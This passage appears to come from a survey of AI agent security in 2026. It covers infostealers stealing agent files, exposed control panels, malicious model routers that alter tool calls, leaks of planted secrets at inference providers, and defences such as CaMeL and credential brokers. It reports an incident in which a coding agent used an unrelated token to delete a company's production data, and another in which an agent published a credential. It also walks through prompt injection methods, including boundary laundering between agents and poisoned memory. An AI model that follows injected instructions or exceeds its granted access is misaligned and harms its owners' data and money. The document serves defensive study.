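The private key could let a thief sign messages as the victim's device. The memory file could be as useful as the keys, since it may include where the owner works and who they write to. But Hudson Rock infers the file's probable contents from the agent's instructions, and it doesn't report that anyone used the stolen files.

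The malware probably wasn't looking for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock says it had no OpenClaw module and took the files in a broad sweep. Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack* says the program, apparently a Vidar variant, searched for terms such as "token" and "private key", which occur in OpenClaw's files. Hudson Rock's account is less consistent, because it also gives OpenClaw's folder as an example of the directory names the malware searched for, and someone would have had to add that name to the list.

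Earlier that month, Hudson Rock's *AI Agents' Most Downloaded Skill Is Discovered to Be an Infostealer* (2026) had made a stronger claim, that RedLine and Lumma were already adapting to steal agents' files. It printed a short list of target files but named no malware sample that contained the list. The article is also unreliable on the attack in its headline, since the text describes the fake VS Code extension instead of the skill that Meller found.

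The wider prediction came true within months, mainly for coding assistants. In August, Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) described malware with a component that takes data from eight programs, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot but not OpenClaw. Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, reported a similar warning from Symantec in October. InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026) reported that a third piece of malware, Warden Stealer, had infected more than 130,000 machines since August by SpyCloud's count. Many of those machines may have had no AI tools on them.

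Infostealer operators can target another agent with little work. Rubín explains in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* that many infostealers fetch their list of files to steal from the operator's server. If the operator adds a folder to the list, machines that are already infected will start sending its contents. Rubín's employer, the antivirus company Gen, detected two infostealers with rules for stealing agents' folders among tens of thousands of its Windows users over three months. In many of these cases, the antivirus software may have stopped the infostealer before it stole anything.

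How much a thief can access depends on how the agent is set up. SOCRadar points out that a coding agent may hold tokens for its owner's code, cloud accounts and package catalogues, so one stolen folder can expose all of them. But Rubín notes that some connections use short-lived credentials or ask the owner to approve access again. Saved conversations lack these protections and can contain source code, pasted passwords and unfinished inventions. Of these, the owner can cancel only the passwords.

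### Control panels open to the internet

A thief may not need malware if an agent's control panel is reachable from the internet. OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but owners who run it on a rented server sometimes open it to the whole internet. Several companies counted these exposed installations in early 2026.

On 31 January, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 public web pages with the control panel's title. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 for the security company Bitsight over about two weeks. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, reported the highest figures, first more than 40,000 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*) and later more than 135,000 (*More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*).

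| Count by | Period in 2026 | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard, early count | February | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard, later count | February | More than 135,000 |

Part of the increase must be real growth, since OpenClaw was spreading quickly, but the counts also measure different things. Censys took a snapshot and searched only for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any panel that already used the name OpenClaw. Cruz's total covers a longer period and may include installations that were online only briefly. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses, so counting addresses instead would cut its early figure by more than a quarter.

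Censys's search shows that a stranger can load an exposed panel's page, but the panel may still ask for a token. O'Reilly's earlier finds were more serious because keys and conversations were readable inside. Software flaws can also let an attacker in without a token. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flagged 35.4% of the installations as vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine reported 63% from the same company's research.

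SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed installations with earlier breaches. Infosecurity Magazine took this as a sign that attackers were already getting into systems through exposed agents, but a link to an earlier breach doesn't show that anyone got in through OpenClaw. The owner may have had other security problems, or a previous customer of the hosting company may have used the same IP address.

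A stolen log is more dangerous if the agent's owner has opened its panel to the internet, because whoever buys the log may then be able to use a gateway token, like the one Hudson Rock found, to connect to the agent and give it orders. If the agent accepts connections only from its own machine, the token is of little use to an outsider.

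## Resellers and gateways between agents and models

Many agents send their requests to the language model through a router, whose operator can read the requests and change the responses. In 2026, researchers found that a small share of cheap routers were tampering with agents' commands, and that attackers had broken into at least three of the companies that routers send their traffic to.

### What a router can read and change

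When an agent contacts a provider such as Anthropic directly, the request stays encrypted between the agent's machine and the provider's. To use a router, the agent's owner enters its address in the agent's settings in place of the provider's. The encryption then ends at the router, which decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the full text of every prompt, response and tool call exists inside the router while it handles the request. Routers normally work this way, so the operator doesn't have to break into anything to read that text.

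Suppose an owner asks a coding agent to repair a website:

1. The agent opens a settings file that contains the password for the site's database.
2. The agent's software adds the file to the model's input and sends it to the router, whose operator can now read the password.
3. The model produces a request to install a harmless package called chart-tools.
4. The router replaces that name with the name of a malicious package and sends the request on to the agent.
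5. The agent installs the malicious package with its owner's permissions.

The router receives the password more than once because the agent's software resends the whole conversation with each call. If the agent reads the password just before the fourth of 40 calls, the router receives it 37 times. A router that chooses a provider separately for each call may also send the password to several companies.

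Changing the tool call gives an attacker more control than prompt injection does. The router writes the command itself, so even a model that resisted every injection would offer no protection. The agent can't detect the change. Providers could digitally sign each response, and the signature would no longer match if someone altered the text, but *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) reports that no major provider signs its tool calls.

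The owner's OpenAI or Anthropic key is usually safe from a reseller, because the agent logs in with a key the router issued. The secrets at risk are the ones the agent encounters while working.

### A test of 428 routers

The main study of dishonest routers is *Your Agent Is Mine*, by Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026). They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. To test for theft, they used canary credentials, which are fake secrets that report any attempt to use them, and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet containing some ether.

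| What happened | Routers | Share of 428 |
|---|---|---|
| The router inserted malicious code into tool calls | 9 | 2.1% |
| Someone used the planted Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials | 17 | 4.0% |
| Someone took ether from the planted wallet | 1 | 0.2% |
| The router used triggers to avoid detection | 2 | 0.5% |

Liu and colleagues describe two ways for a malicious router to avoid detection. It can alter only the commands that install software, where a changed package name is easy to overlook, or it can deliver malicious code only under certain conditions, such as after a customer has sent many requests. A researcher who stopped testing before then would record the router as clean, so the count of nine malicious routers is a minimum.

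The 17 cases of stolen AWS credentials are weaker evidence against the routers' operators. They show that someone who could see the traffic tried the keys. That could have been the operator, an intruder, or another company that sold the operator access.

Of the paid routers, 1 in 28 injected malicious code, or 3.6%. Of the free ones, 8 in 400 did, or 2.0%. It would be a mistake to conclude that paid routers are more dangerous, because the paid rate depends on a single router. If 2% of paid routers were malicious, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 28 would be

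1 − (1 − 0.02)^28 ≈ 0.43.

The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 18% for the paid rate and about 0.9% to 3.9% for the free rate, so the study doesn't show whether paid routers are safer than free ones.

Even these intervals are valid only if the researchers drew their routers at random from the whole market, which was impossible because no complete list of routers exists. They took routers from discount shops and public communities, so the results are weak evidence about large commercial services such as OpenRouter or gateways that companies run for themselves. They also counted routers rather than customers, so a router with three users counts as much as one with 100,000. One person may run several routers under different names.

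Setting up a router takes little skill. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that New API, a free template for building one, had 1.25 million downloads. The number of routers is certainly far lower, since servers often download the same software repeatedly. The paper also points out that the count of malicious routers doesn't cover what happened to the agents that received altered responses. Nobody knows how many of those agents ran the injected code.

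### Honest routers with bad suppliers

A router can expose its customers even if its operator is honest. Cheap routers need a supply of model access, which an operator may get from a leaked key or someone else's unprotected server. Liu and colleagues ran two decoy experiments in which they supplied that access themselves.

In one of two experiments, researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, which strangers used to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4 and run more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the other, the researchers set up decoys with weak security and waited for people to send traffic through them. The decoys handled 2 billion billed tokens, including 440 Codex sessions that contained 99 credentials.

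That is about one credential for every 4.4 sessions. At that rate, a router that carried 100 coding sessions a day would collect more than 20 credentials a day. Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 93 possible credentials in about eight million Moltbook posts and comments. A secret appears on Moltbook only if an agent writes it into a post, whereas the agent's software automatically sends the router every file the agent reads.

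In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), the agent was already in "YOLO mode", which lets it run commands without asking for approval. A malicious router could have run commands on those users' machines without their approval. The share is probably lower among coding agents in general, because people who send their work through an unknown server are presumably less careful than most. Some of these users may have known they were using somebody else's access. Others may have been customers of a reseller that had added the decoy to its suppliers.

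### Two million planted secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, ran a much larger experiment that also covered the companies behind the routers. He published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

Between July and November, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists the secrets they planted: AWS keys tied to an empty account, passwords for test servers, unique web links and references to private code. Each secret went into only one prompt, sent to one provider, so if anyone later used it, the team could tell which prompt had leaked and which provider had received it.

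The team found that attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers, which run models on their own servers. The earliest theft was in mid-July, and none of the three knew about the break-ins until Moore told them. The attackers almost certainly also copied real customers' prompts, because the providers were processing those alongside the planted ones.

In the largest breach, attackers took about 200 AWS keys during a few short periods in late October. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), they stole every request the researchers sent in those periods, including some that the provider rejected before a model ran. The attackers must therefore have been copying traffic as it arrived. They tried some keys within hours. They used the stolen keys to look for stored files and more secrets, and to try to create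 new keys for Bedrock, Amazon's paid service for using AI models. One key that the researchers planted on 21 October was in use the next day and still in use three weeks later.

Moore doesn't name the three providers, but Together AI is probably one of them, since the dates in its disclosure fit Moore's earliest breach. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes that disclosure, made on 21 November. Together had collected samples of customers' prompts for testing, mostly on four days between 24 June and 14 July, and stored them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a working credential for that repository in the company's public code, without any hostile instruction, and an outsider used it to download the samples. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

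On 9 November, another provider, NEAR AI, disclosed a break-in that may be unrelated to Moore's findings. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, a free program for running language models, to take control of one of the company's servers. On 8 November the intruder could have watched customers' requests as the server processed them, including requests in a mode that NEAR AI sells as confidential. The intruder also took the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system.

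The 200 stolen keys amount to 0.01% of the two million prompts, but the true share of prompts copied could be much larger, because a planted key reveals a thief only if the thief tries to use it. Someone who copied prompts to read a company's source code, or who recognised the keys as bait, would have gone unnoticed.

### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

Some secrets leaked without a break-in. Moore's team also sent prompts through an online marketplace where anyone with access to a model can resell it, and where each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Several sellers turned on request logging, a standard feature that let them keep everything their customers sent.

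These sellers seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to the team's test servers. The same computer was also used to test several of the planted AWS keys. This was a minor crime compared with the breaches at the hosting providers, but a customer who had sent a real password would have been no better off.

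Moore's team had sent one of the keys tested on that Mac only to a different router, which was secretly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Liu and colleagues had demonstrated the same problem with their decoys, but this case involved a working service. Checking a router's reputation doesn't tell a customer which other companies will handle the request.

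The team tried to map these hidden connections by tracing about 2,000 routes, and found several hundred systems that it couldn't identify. It also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. The Hacker News doesn't report what the added text was for. It could have been harmless instructions, but a seller who can add text to a prompt can also give the model instructions that the customer never sees. Customers who pay by the token might also be charged for the extra text, which would come to about 200,000 tokens a day for an agent that makes 200 calls.

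### Zero Data Retention

Many providers offer a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which they promise not to store prompts and responses routinely after processing a request. The attackers could copy a request before anyone deleted it, so the setting made no difference to them in some or all of the three breaches, depending on how many requests used it.

Moore's team also found a Chinese AI lab whose systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention, the share was about two-thirds. The lab's systems also opened links in prompts the team sent through American hosting companies that resell its models, so those prompts, or at least their links, had reached the lab.

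Moore doesn't name the lab, but MiniMax published an explanation on 24 November that closely matches this behaviour. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises it. MiniMax said that an automatic security system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in its security logs and opened some of them, including links from requests marked Zero Data Retention. MiniMax has turned the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from those logs. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached outsiders.

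An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used password, because security software often opens links to check for malware, and an opened link may still be private. If MiniMax is the lab, however, its explanation doesn't cover everything the team saw. A program running on another company's cloud tried to copy the private code that the prompts mentioned, and did so only for that lab's models.

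Prompts can survive for weeks after they are sent. In one incident, someone posted a prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the team sent the prompt. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link on three computers and three phones. Dragos had by then disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have got the rest from a stored copy of the prompt. The most likely explanation is fairly innocent, that employees were investigating Dragos's complaint.

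OpenRouter, which connects customers to many hosting providers, acted on the findings three days after Moore published them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection for one model). Some of these withdrawals were only precautionary. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

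By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. They may not be the three that attackers broke into, because OpenRouter was also responding to evidence that some providers had ignored their own data policies.

### Gateways that hold everyone's keys

A company can avoid resellers by running its own router, usually called a gateway. LiteLLM is a widely used program for this. The company stores its real keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers in the gateway, which issues separate internal keys to employees and their agents. Employees never handle the real keys, and the company can cancel one person's access without affecting anyone else's.

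The drawback of a gateway is that a single break-in can expose all the keys. According to Microsoft (2026), a LiteLLM gateway may hold the providers' keys, the master key that controls the gateway, records of the internal keys, and the login details for its database. Microsoft investigated an attack in which intruders ran commands inside such a gateway, which put these secrets within their reach.

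Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes how attackers could run commands on a LiteLLM gateway without logging in. LiteLLM can connect to tools through MCP, and a tool's settings can include a command that starts it. LiteLLM checked new settings by running that command, so anyone who could submit settings could run any command on the gateway. Submitting settings would normally require a login, but a second flaw, in a web component called Starlette, let attackers skip it. Wiz notes that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combined the two flaws.

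Attackers can also reach a gateway through its software updates. In March 2026, attackers compromised the LiteLLM package. Such an attack works even if the gateway is closed to the internet, because the company running the gateway installs the malicious code on the machine that holds its keys.

Wiz also recorded attackers using prompt injection against other AI tools, including LangChain and Flowise. They sent prompts meant to make an agent run a command on its host machine. Because they couldn't see the agent's reply, they needed another way to tell whether the command had run, such as a connection to a server they controlled. These recorded attempts are better evidence of criminal prompt injection than tools advertised on forums, but they don't show that any agent ran the command.

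Much of the search for keys is now automatic. Amazon reported in November 2026 that AI agents were hunting for the kind of keys that gateways hold. Thieves can test a key within seconds of taking it. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) describes its author's decoy servers, which give out fake AWS keys. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took a key and, ten seconds later, made 19 attempts to use a small Amazon language model with it. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took another and tried the same model, also after ten seconds. AWS refused every request. A person could not type that fast, but an ordinary script could have done this as easily as an AI agent. The choice of a language model suggests that the thieves wanted AI access in particular.

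On 1 November, Moore's attackers used ARTEX, an AI-driven security testing tool, but only to confirm that the keys they had already stolen still worked.

### Where discounted access comes from

According to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, customers buy discounted AI access to save money, to use models they can't otherwise get, or to stay fairly anonymous. Some packages charge per request, regardless of length. This pricing suits agents, which send a long conversation with every call, and the seller can read all of that text.

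A reseller can't offer discounts of 70% to 90% if it buys access at the normal price. At an 80% discount, it would pay a provider $100 for usage that it sells for $20. Unit 42, which calls these services "transfer stations", makes the same point. Resellers offering such discounts need access that costs them little or nothing, which they can get from several sources.

Resellers' simplest source of access is free credit for new customers. Poison Claude, a service that collected $100 sign-up credits from Amazon's cloud, had nearly 900 active users. Okta learned this because the operators had left part of their system exposed. If each user consumed $100 of access a month at normal prices, the operators would need about 900 new accounts every month, which a program that fills in registration forms could easily create.

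Credits for start-ups are worth far more than the $100 sign-up credits. Google offers up to $350,000 and Anthropic up to $100,000. Ecomagent.in says it can sell unlimited tokens cheaply because it uses start-up credits. This is the seller's own claim, but Okta describes criminals using bots to register fake accounts and pool the credits.

Other resellers use stolen access. Besides the session tokens found in infostealer logs, thieves sell companies' entire developer accounts. According to Unit 42, someone who controls such an account can create new API keys, turn on more models, remove the spending limit and disable the alerts that would warn the owner. Because they can create new keys, cancelling one doesn't cut off their access, as it would if they had stolen only that key.

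A seller might also subsidise the price to read the prompts. The customer may not get the model they paid for, since an agent can't tell whether a router has returned the provider's answer or a substitute.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models. Resale makes attackers harder to trace because their requests reach the provider through the reseller's accounts. If the provider closes one account, the reseller can switch to another. When an account is stolen, the requests seem to come from the company it was stolen from.

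## Limiting what a hijacked agent or a stolen key can do

No known defence stops every prompt injection, and owners cannot prevent every credential leak. Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 therefore try to limit what an attacker gains when an attack succeeds. Several work well in tests, but they usually make the agent less useful, and none fully prevents a hijacked agent from misusing access that its task requires.

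### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties that are dangerous in combination:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment, or communicate with the outside world.

Meta advises that, until models can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, unless the developer has another reliable way to check them.

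The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harms other than data theft. An agent that reads web pages and can delete files on a company's server needs supervision even if it can't send anything.

Suppose that an owner's agent reads Moltbook, has access to the owner's email and can post. It has all three properties, so the owner has to remove one:

| Property removed | What the owner changes | What the owner loses |
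|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The agent stops reading Moltbook and reads email only from trusted people | The forum, and help with messages from strangers |
| Private data | The owner disconnects the inbox and moves the agent to a machine with no keys or personal files | The personal assistant |
| Acting and communicating | The owner approves every post, vote and email, and restricts web requests | The agent's ability to work alone |

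An agent that leaves Moltbook still takes in untrustworthy input if it reads email, because anyone can send it a message. Even mail from a friend may be hostile if someone has broken into the friend's account. Disconnecting the inbox doesn't remove all private data either, since an OpenClaw agent's own folders contain keys and notes about its owner.

Approval preserves the most features but takes the owner's time. An agent that comments on Moltbook every 30 minutes would request 48 approvals a day for comments alone. Most owners would probably soon approve them without reading them, and Meta acknowledges that blind confirmation can defeat the rule.

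It would be easier to run two agents, one for Moltbook and one for email. The Moltbook agent would have no private data and could post freely. The email agent would still have all three properties, so the owner would have to approve its outgoing mail or let it write only to known recipients. The two agents would also need separate memory folders, because otherwise the Moltbook agent could save a hostile instruction that the email agent later followed.

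An agent that follows the rule can still do harm. The Moltbook agent in this example could obey Hackerclaw's request for upvotes or publish an injection aimed at other agents, because neither requires private data. Meta intends the rule to prevent only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. The rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, or false statements that an attacker causes it to include in its answers.

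### Teams that break the rule together

The Rule of Two can also fail when several agents work together. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. Only one agent read email, and it had no access to the firm's records or bank. The others could see private data and act, but never read email directly. Each agent therefore followed the rule, but the agents passed text to one another.

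Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with an added note instructing any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the agent changed the account in 7 of those. No money went to the attacker because the team had approved each invoice with the old account details before the change, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account.

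To find such problems in advance, Alhindi draws an arrow from each agent to every agent that can receive its text, then follows the arrows from the sources of untrusted text and private data. If both can reach an agent that can act, the team breaks the rule. Here, a small program with no language model replaced the email agent and extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The attack then failed in all 40 runs.

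That worked because the team needed only four fields. A team that has to summarise a customer's complaint needs the full text, so its owner would instead have to cut links between agents or take away some of their access. On Moltbook, text can travel from any poster to any reader, and an owner can't see or change most of those links.

### Keeping instructions and data apart

Another approach is to let a model read hostile text while preventing that text from controlling the agent. *L3M* (2026) describes a simple version for an agent that sorts bug reports. A second model, with no access to tools or files, reads each report instead of the agent and answers one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. Ordinary software converts the answer to "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes only that word to the agent. A hostile report can still cause a wrong answer,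 but it can't deliver instructions to the agent.

One word is too little information for most tasks. In *Twin Agent* (2026), the model that reads untrusted text can pass limited hints to a separate model that takes actions. The hints make the agent more useful, but they may also carry some of the attacker's influence.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a colleague:

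1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the notes. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The software keeps track of where the summary came from. Before sending it, the software checks the user's security rules, which might forbid sending private data to outsiders.

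If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, that instruction may spoil the summary, but it can't add another email to the program. Willison had earlier suggested dividing the work between two models, and CaMeL adds the fixed program and data tracking to that design.

### How much usefulness CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reported that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while completing a comparable share of tasks. Tests in 2026 confirmed the security result but showed a much larger loss of usefulness.

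*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. An agent without a defence completed 68 in the paper's main test. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a rival design, also found that agents using CaMeL completed fewer than half of ordinary tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) tested new attacks designed to fill gaps in existing tests. CaMeL reduced their success rate from 17.5% without a defence to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks.

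Some of CaMeL's apparent security comes from these failures. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested it with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found 5,581 cases in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls, typically retrieving some data and then stopping. Stopping early prevents many attacks but leaves the agent of little use to its owner. In *ToolFence*'s (2026) tests, CaMeL was also much slower than simpler defences because its planning model has to write whole programs.

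CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks in which a main agent delegates work to specialist agents. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

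These models also seem to need CaMeL less. In a separate test of prompt injection, CaMeL cut the average success rate across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all the successful attacks were on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5. But these attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that human attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on whether the model recognises an attack.

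### Where CaMeL's guarantee ends

That protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and used three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One agent fetched the records and another summarised them, and the planted text reached neither agent's planning model. The summary then became part of a message to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a request from its user. That agent sent the applicants' details to the attacker's address as well as to the intended recipient.

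The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. They fixed it by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planner can't see. No attack succeeded after that, and usefulness fell by only about three more points. This works for a team with one operator, who can make all the agents use the two channels, but strangers' agents on Moltbook don't have to use them.

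Memory causes a similar problem. Chang and colleagues point out that a defence may treat an email as untrusted but later trust a note saved from it. An attacker can use this to plant an instruction that takes effect only in a later session. To prevent this, the software would also have to control what the agent saves and record where each note came from.

CaMeL suits tasks whose steps the planner can work out in advance. For a Moltbook agent, the program might fetch 15 posts, have the second model choose one and draft a reply, and publish the draft. A hostile post could influence the reply, but it couldn't make the agent run a command. The agent also couldn't follow a link and change its plan because of what it learned, which is much of the appeal of a personal agent. *Kairos* left CaMeL out of its tests of open-ended tasks for this reason. Its own design cut the attack success rate from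 47.0% to 2.7% with no loss on ordinary tasks, but when open-ended tasks included attacks, the agent completed 37.1% of the tasks with the defence and 55.5% without it.

### Making stolen credentials less useful

Long-lived API keys, which a thief can use from any machine, are still the norm for agents. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools. Of these, 53% relied on long-lived keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue limited, temporary credentials.

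There are several ways to limit the damage when a credential leaks:

| Measure | If a thief copies the credential | If a hijacked agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The thief can do only what they allow | The agent can do only what they allow |
| Short lifetime | The credential soon stops working | Little effect, because the agent gets a new one |
| Broker | The agent has no key to reveal | The broker adds the key to the agent's requests |
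| Proof of possession | The token fails without a separate private key | No effect |
| Device-bound session | The session fails on another device | No effect |
| Spending cap | The bill can't exceed the cap | The bill can't exceed the cap |
| Allowlist of source addresses | The key fails from other addresses | No effect |

A hijacked agent makes its requests from the right machine with a valid credential, so only narrow permissions and spending caps clearly restrict it. The other measures are still worth having, because thieves copied most of the keys and sessions described so far and used them on other machines.

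### Narrow permissions and short lifetimes

The main benefit of narrow permissions is that they limit the damage from an agent's mistakes as well as from attacks. *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* (Dodds, 2026) describes an April incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Without any prompt injection, a coding agent that ran into a login problem decided to delete a storage volume, which it assumed held only test data. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production data, which the founder said took nine seconds. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it allowed any operation on the account. The hosting company, Railway, restored the data from backups and now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours.

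Alhindi found that limiting an agent to the functions needed for its task reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks on banking and workplace chat tasks from 48%, with every function available, to 7%. About half of the attacks that still succeeded used the payment function to send money to the attacker. The agent needed that function to pay its user's bills, and permission to make payments doesn't specify who should receive them.

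The 7% is a best case, because Alhindi knew in advance which functions each task required. An owner who sets up a general assistant doesn't know this and would have to allow more functions. The restriction also appeared to reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 68% to 58%, but with only 37 tasks, the test couldn't show whether that drop was real or due to chance.

Short-lived tokens protect best against thieves who act slowly, such as buyers of old infostealer logs. An automated thief can use a token within seconds, as the decoy AWS keys showed. Okta recommends keeping the longer-lived refresh token in the operating system's keychain or a password manager. If it were in a plain file next to the short-lived token, a thief could steal both and keep getting new tokens.

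### Credential brokers

A broker is a program that keeps the real keys outside the agent's reach. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, gives the agent a meaningless placeholder instead of the key. When the agent sends a request to GitHub, for example, a proxy on the host machine checks the destination and adds the real key. The agent can use its GitHub access but can't reveal the key, even if a hostile post leads it to try. NanoClaw, a personal-agent project, does this for all the agent's outside services. Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, reports that Anthropic uses a similar proxy in its service for running agents.

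Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. They searched for the key in the agent's environment and files and in requests to unrelated websites. All 16 security checks passed, which shows that the key stayed hidden in one setup, but the researchers didn't attempt a prompt injection. They judged that a broker does little to reduce the danger of overly broad permissions, because the service still accepts any request the key allows. PocketOS's token would have had the same permissions behind a broker, though its agent couldn't have found it in a stray file.

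A broker also puts many keys in one place. Muse used stand-ins of this kind, but NebuSec reached the stored credentials after breaking out of the agent's container. And a broker protects only the keys it manages. NanoClaw warns that an agent can still read any files its owner shares with it, which might contain a key the owner has forgotten.

Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw also checks each action. In their example, the agent receives a label such as INV_42 and a short summary instead of a full invoice. When the agent proposes sending INV_42 to a particular address, separate software checks that exact request against the owner's rules. If the agent changes the recipient afterwards, the approval no longer counts. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the defence reduced successful attacks from 198 to 4 out of 629, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70% to 61%. Someone still has to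 write rules that distinguish the right recipient from the wrong one.

### Binding a credential to one machine

Proof of possession makes a copied token useless by itself. The agent's software creates a pair of keys and gives the service only the public one. It signs each request with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. DPoP, a standard way of doing this with OAuth, ties each signature to a particular request so a thief can't reuse it for another.

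If Moltbook had stored only public keys and required signatures, the leaked table wouldn't have let anyone impersonate an agent. The leak would still have exposed private messages and let outsiders edit posts directly in the database.

The private key used as proof has to be stored where a thief can't copy it. Hudson Rock found that an infostealer had taken a private key as well as tokens from an OpenClaw user. A security chip can create a key that never leaves the chip, so malware can't copy it, though the malware may still be able to request signatures while it remains on the machine.

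Device-bound session credentials apply the same idea to browser logins. According to Okta, Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, supports them, but each website also has to add support. An earlier defence, which Google introduced in 2024, encrypted sensitive browser data so that only the browser could read it, and infostealer developers quickly found workarounds. Device binding should be harder to defeat because the thief needs the device itself, but its effect on theft will depend on how many sites adopt it.

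### Caps and allowlists

Some older measures, such as spending caps, are easier to adopt. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers cap spending on a key, which limits the bill if someone steals the key. The cap has to block requests once the limit is reached, because an alert like the one Davies received at Google doesn't stop the spending. Even so, a cap doesn't protect data, and a thief who reaches the limit can leave the owner's agent unable to work.

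A service can also accept a key only from listed internet addresses. This suits an agent on a rented server with a fixed address better than one on a laptop that moves between networks. In METR's case, the attacker got into the server, and this restriction wouldn't have blocked any requests sent from there.

An owner can also restrict where the agent may send data. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker for healthcare that allows only approved destinations and limits the size and number of requests. But an approved destination can also receive stolen data. Ganesan describes a 2026 attack in which a crafted title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents. The agents leaked secrets through the code-hosting service, which they needed to reach for their work.

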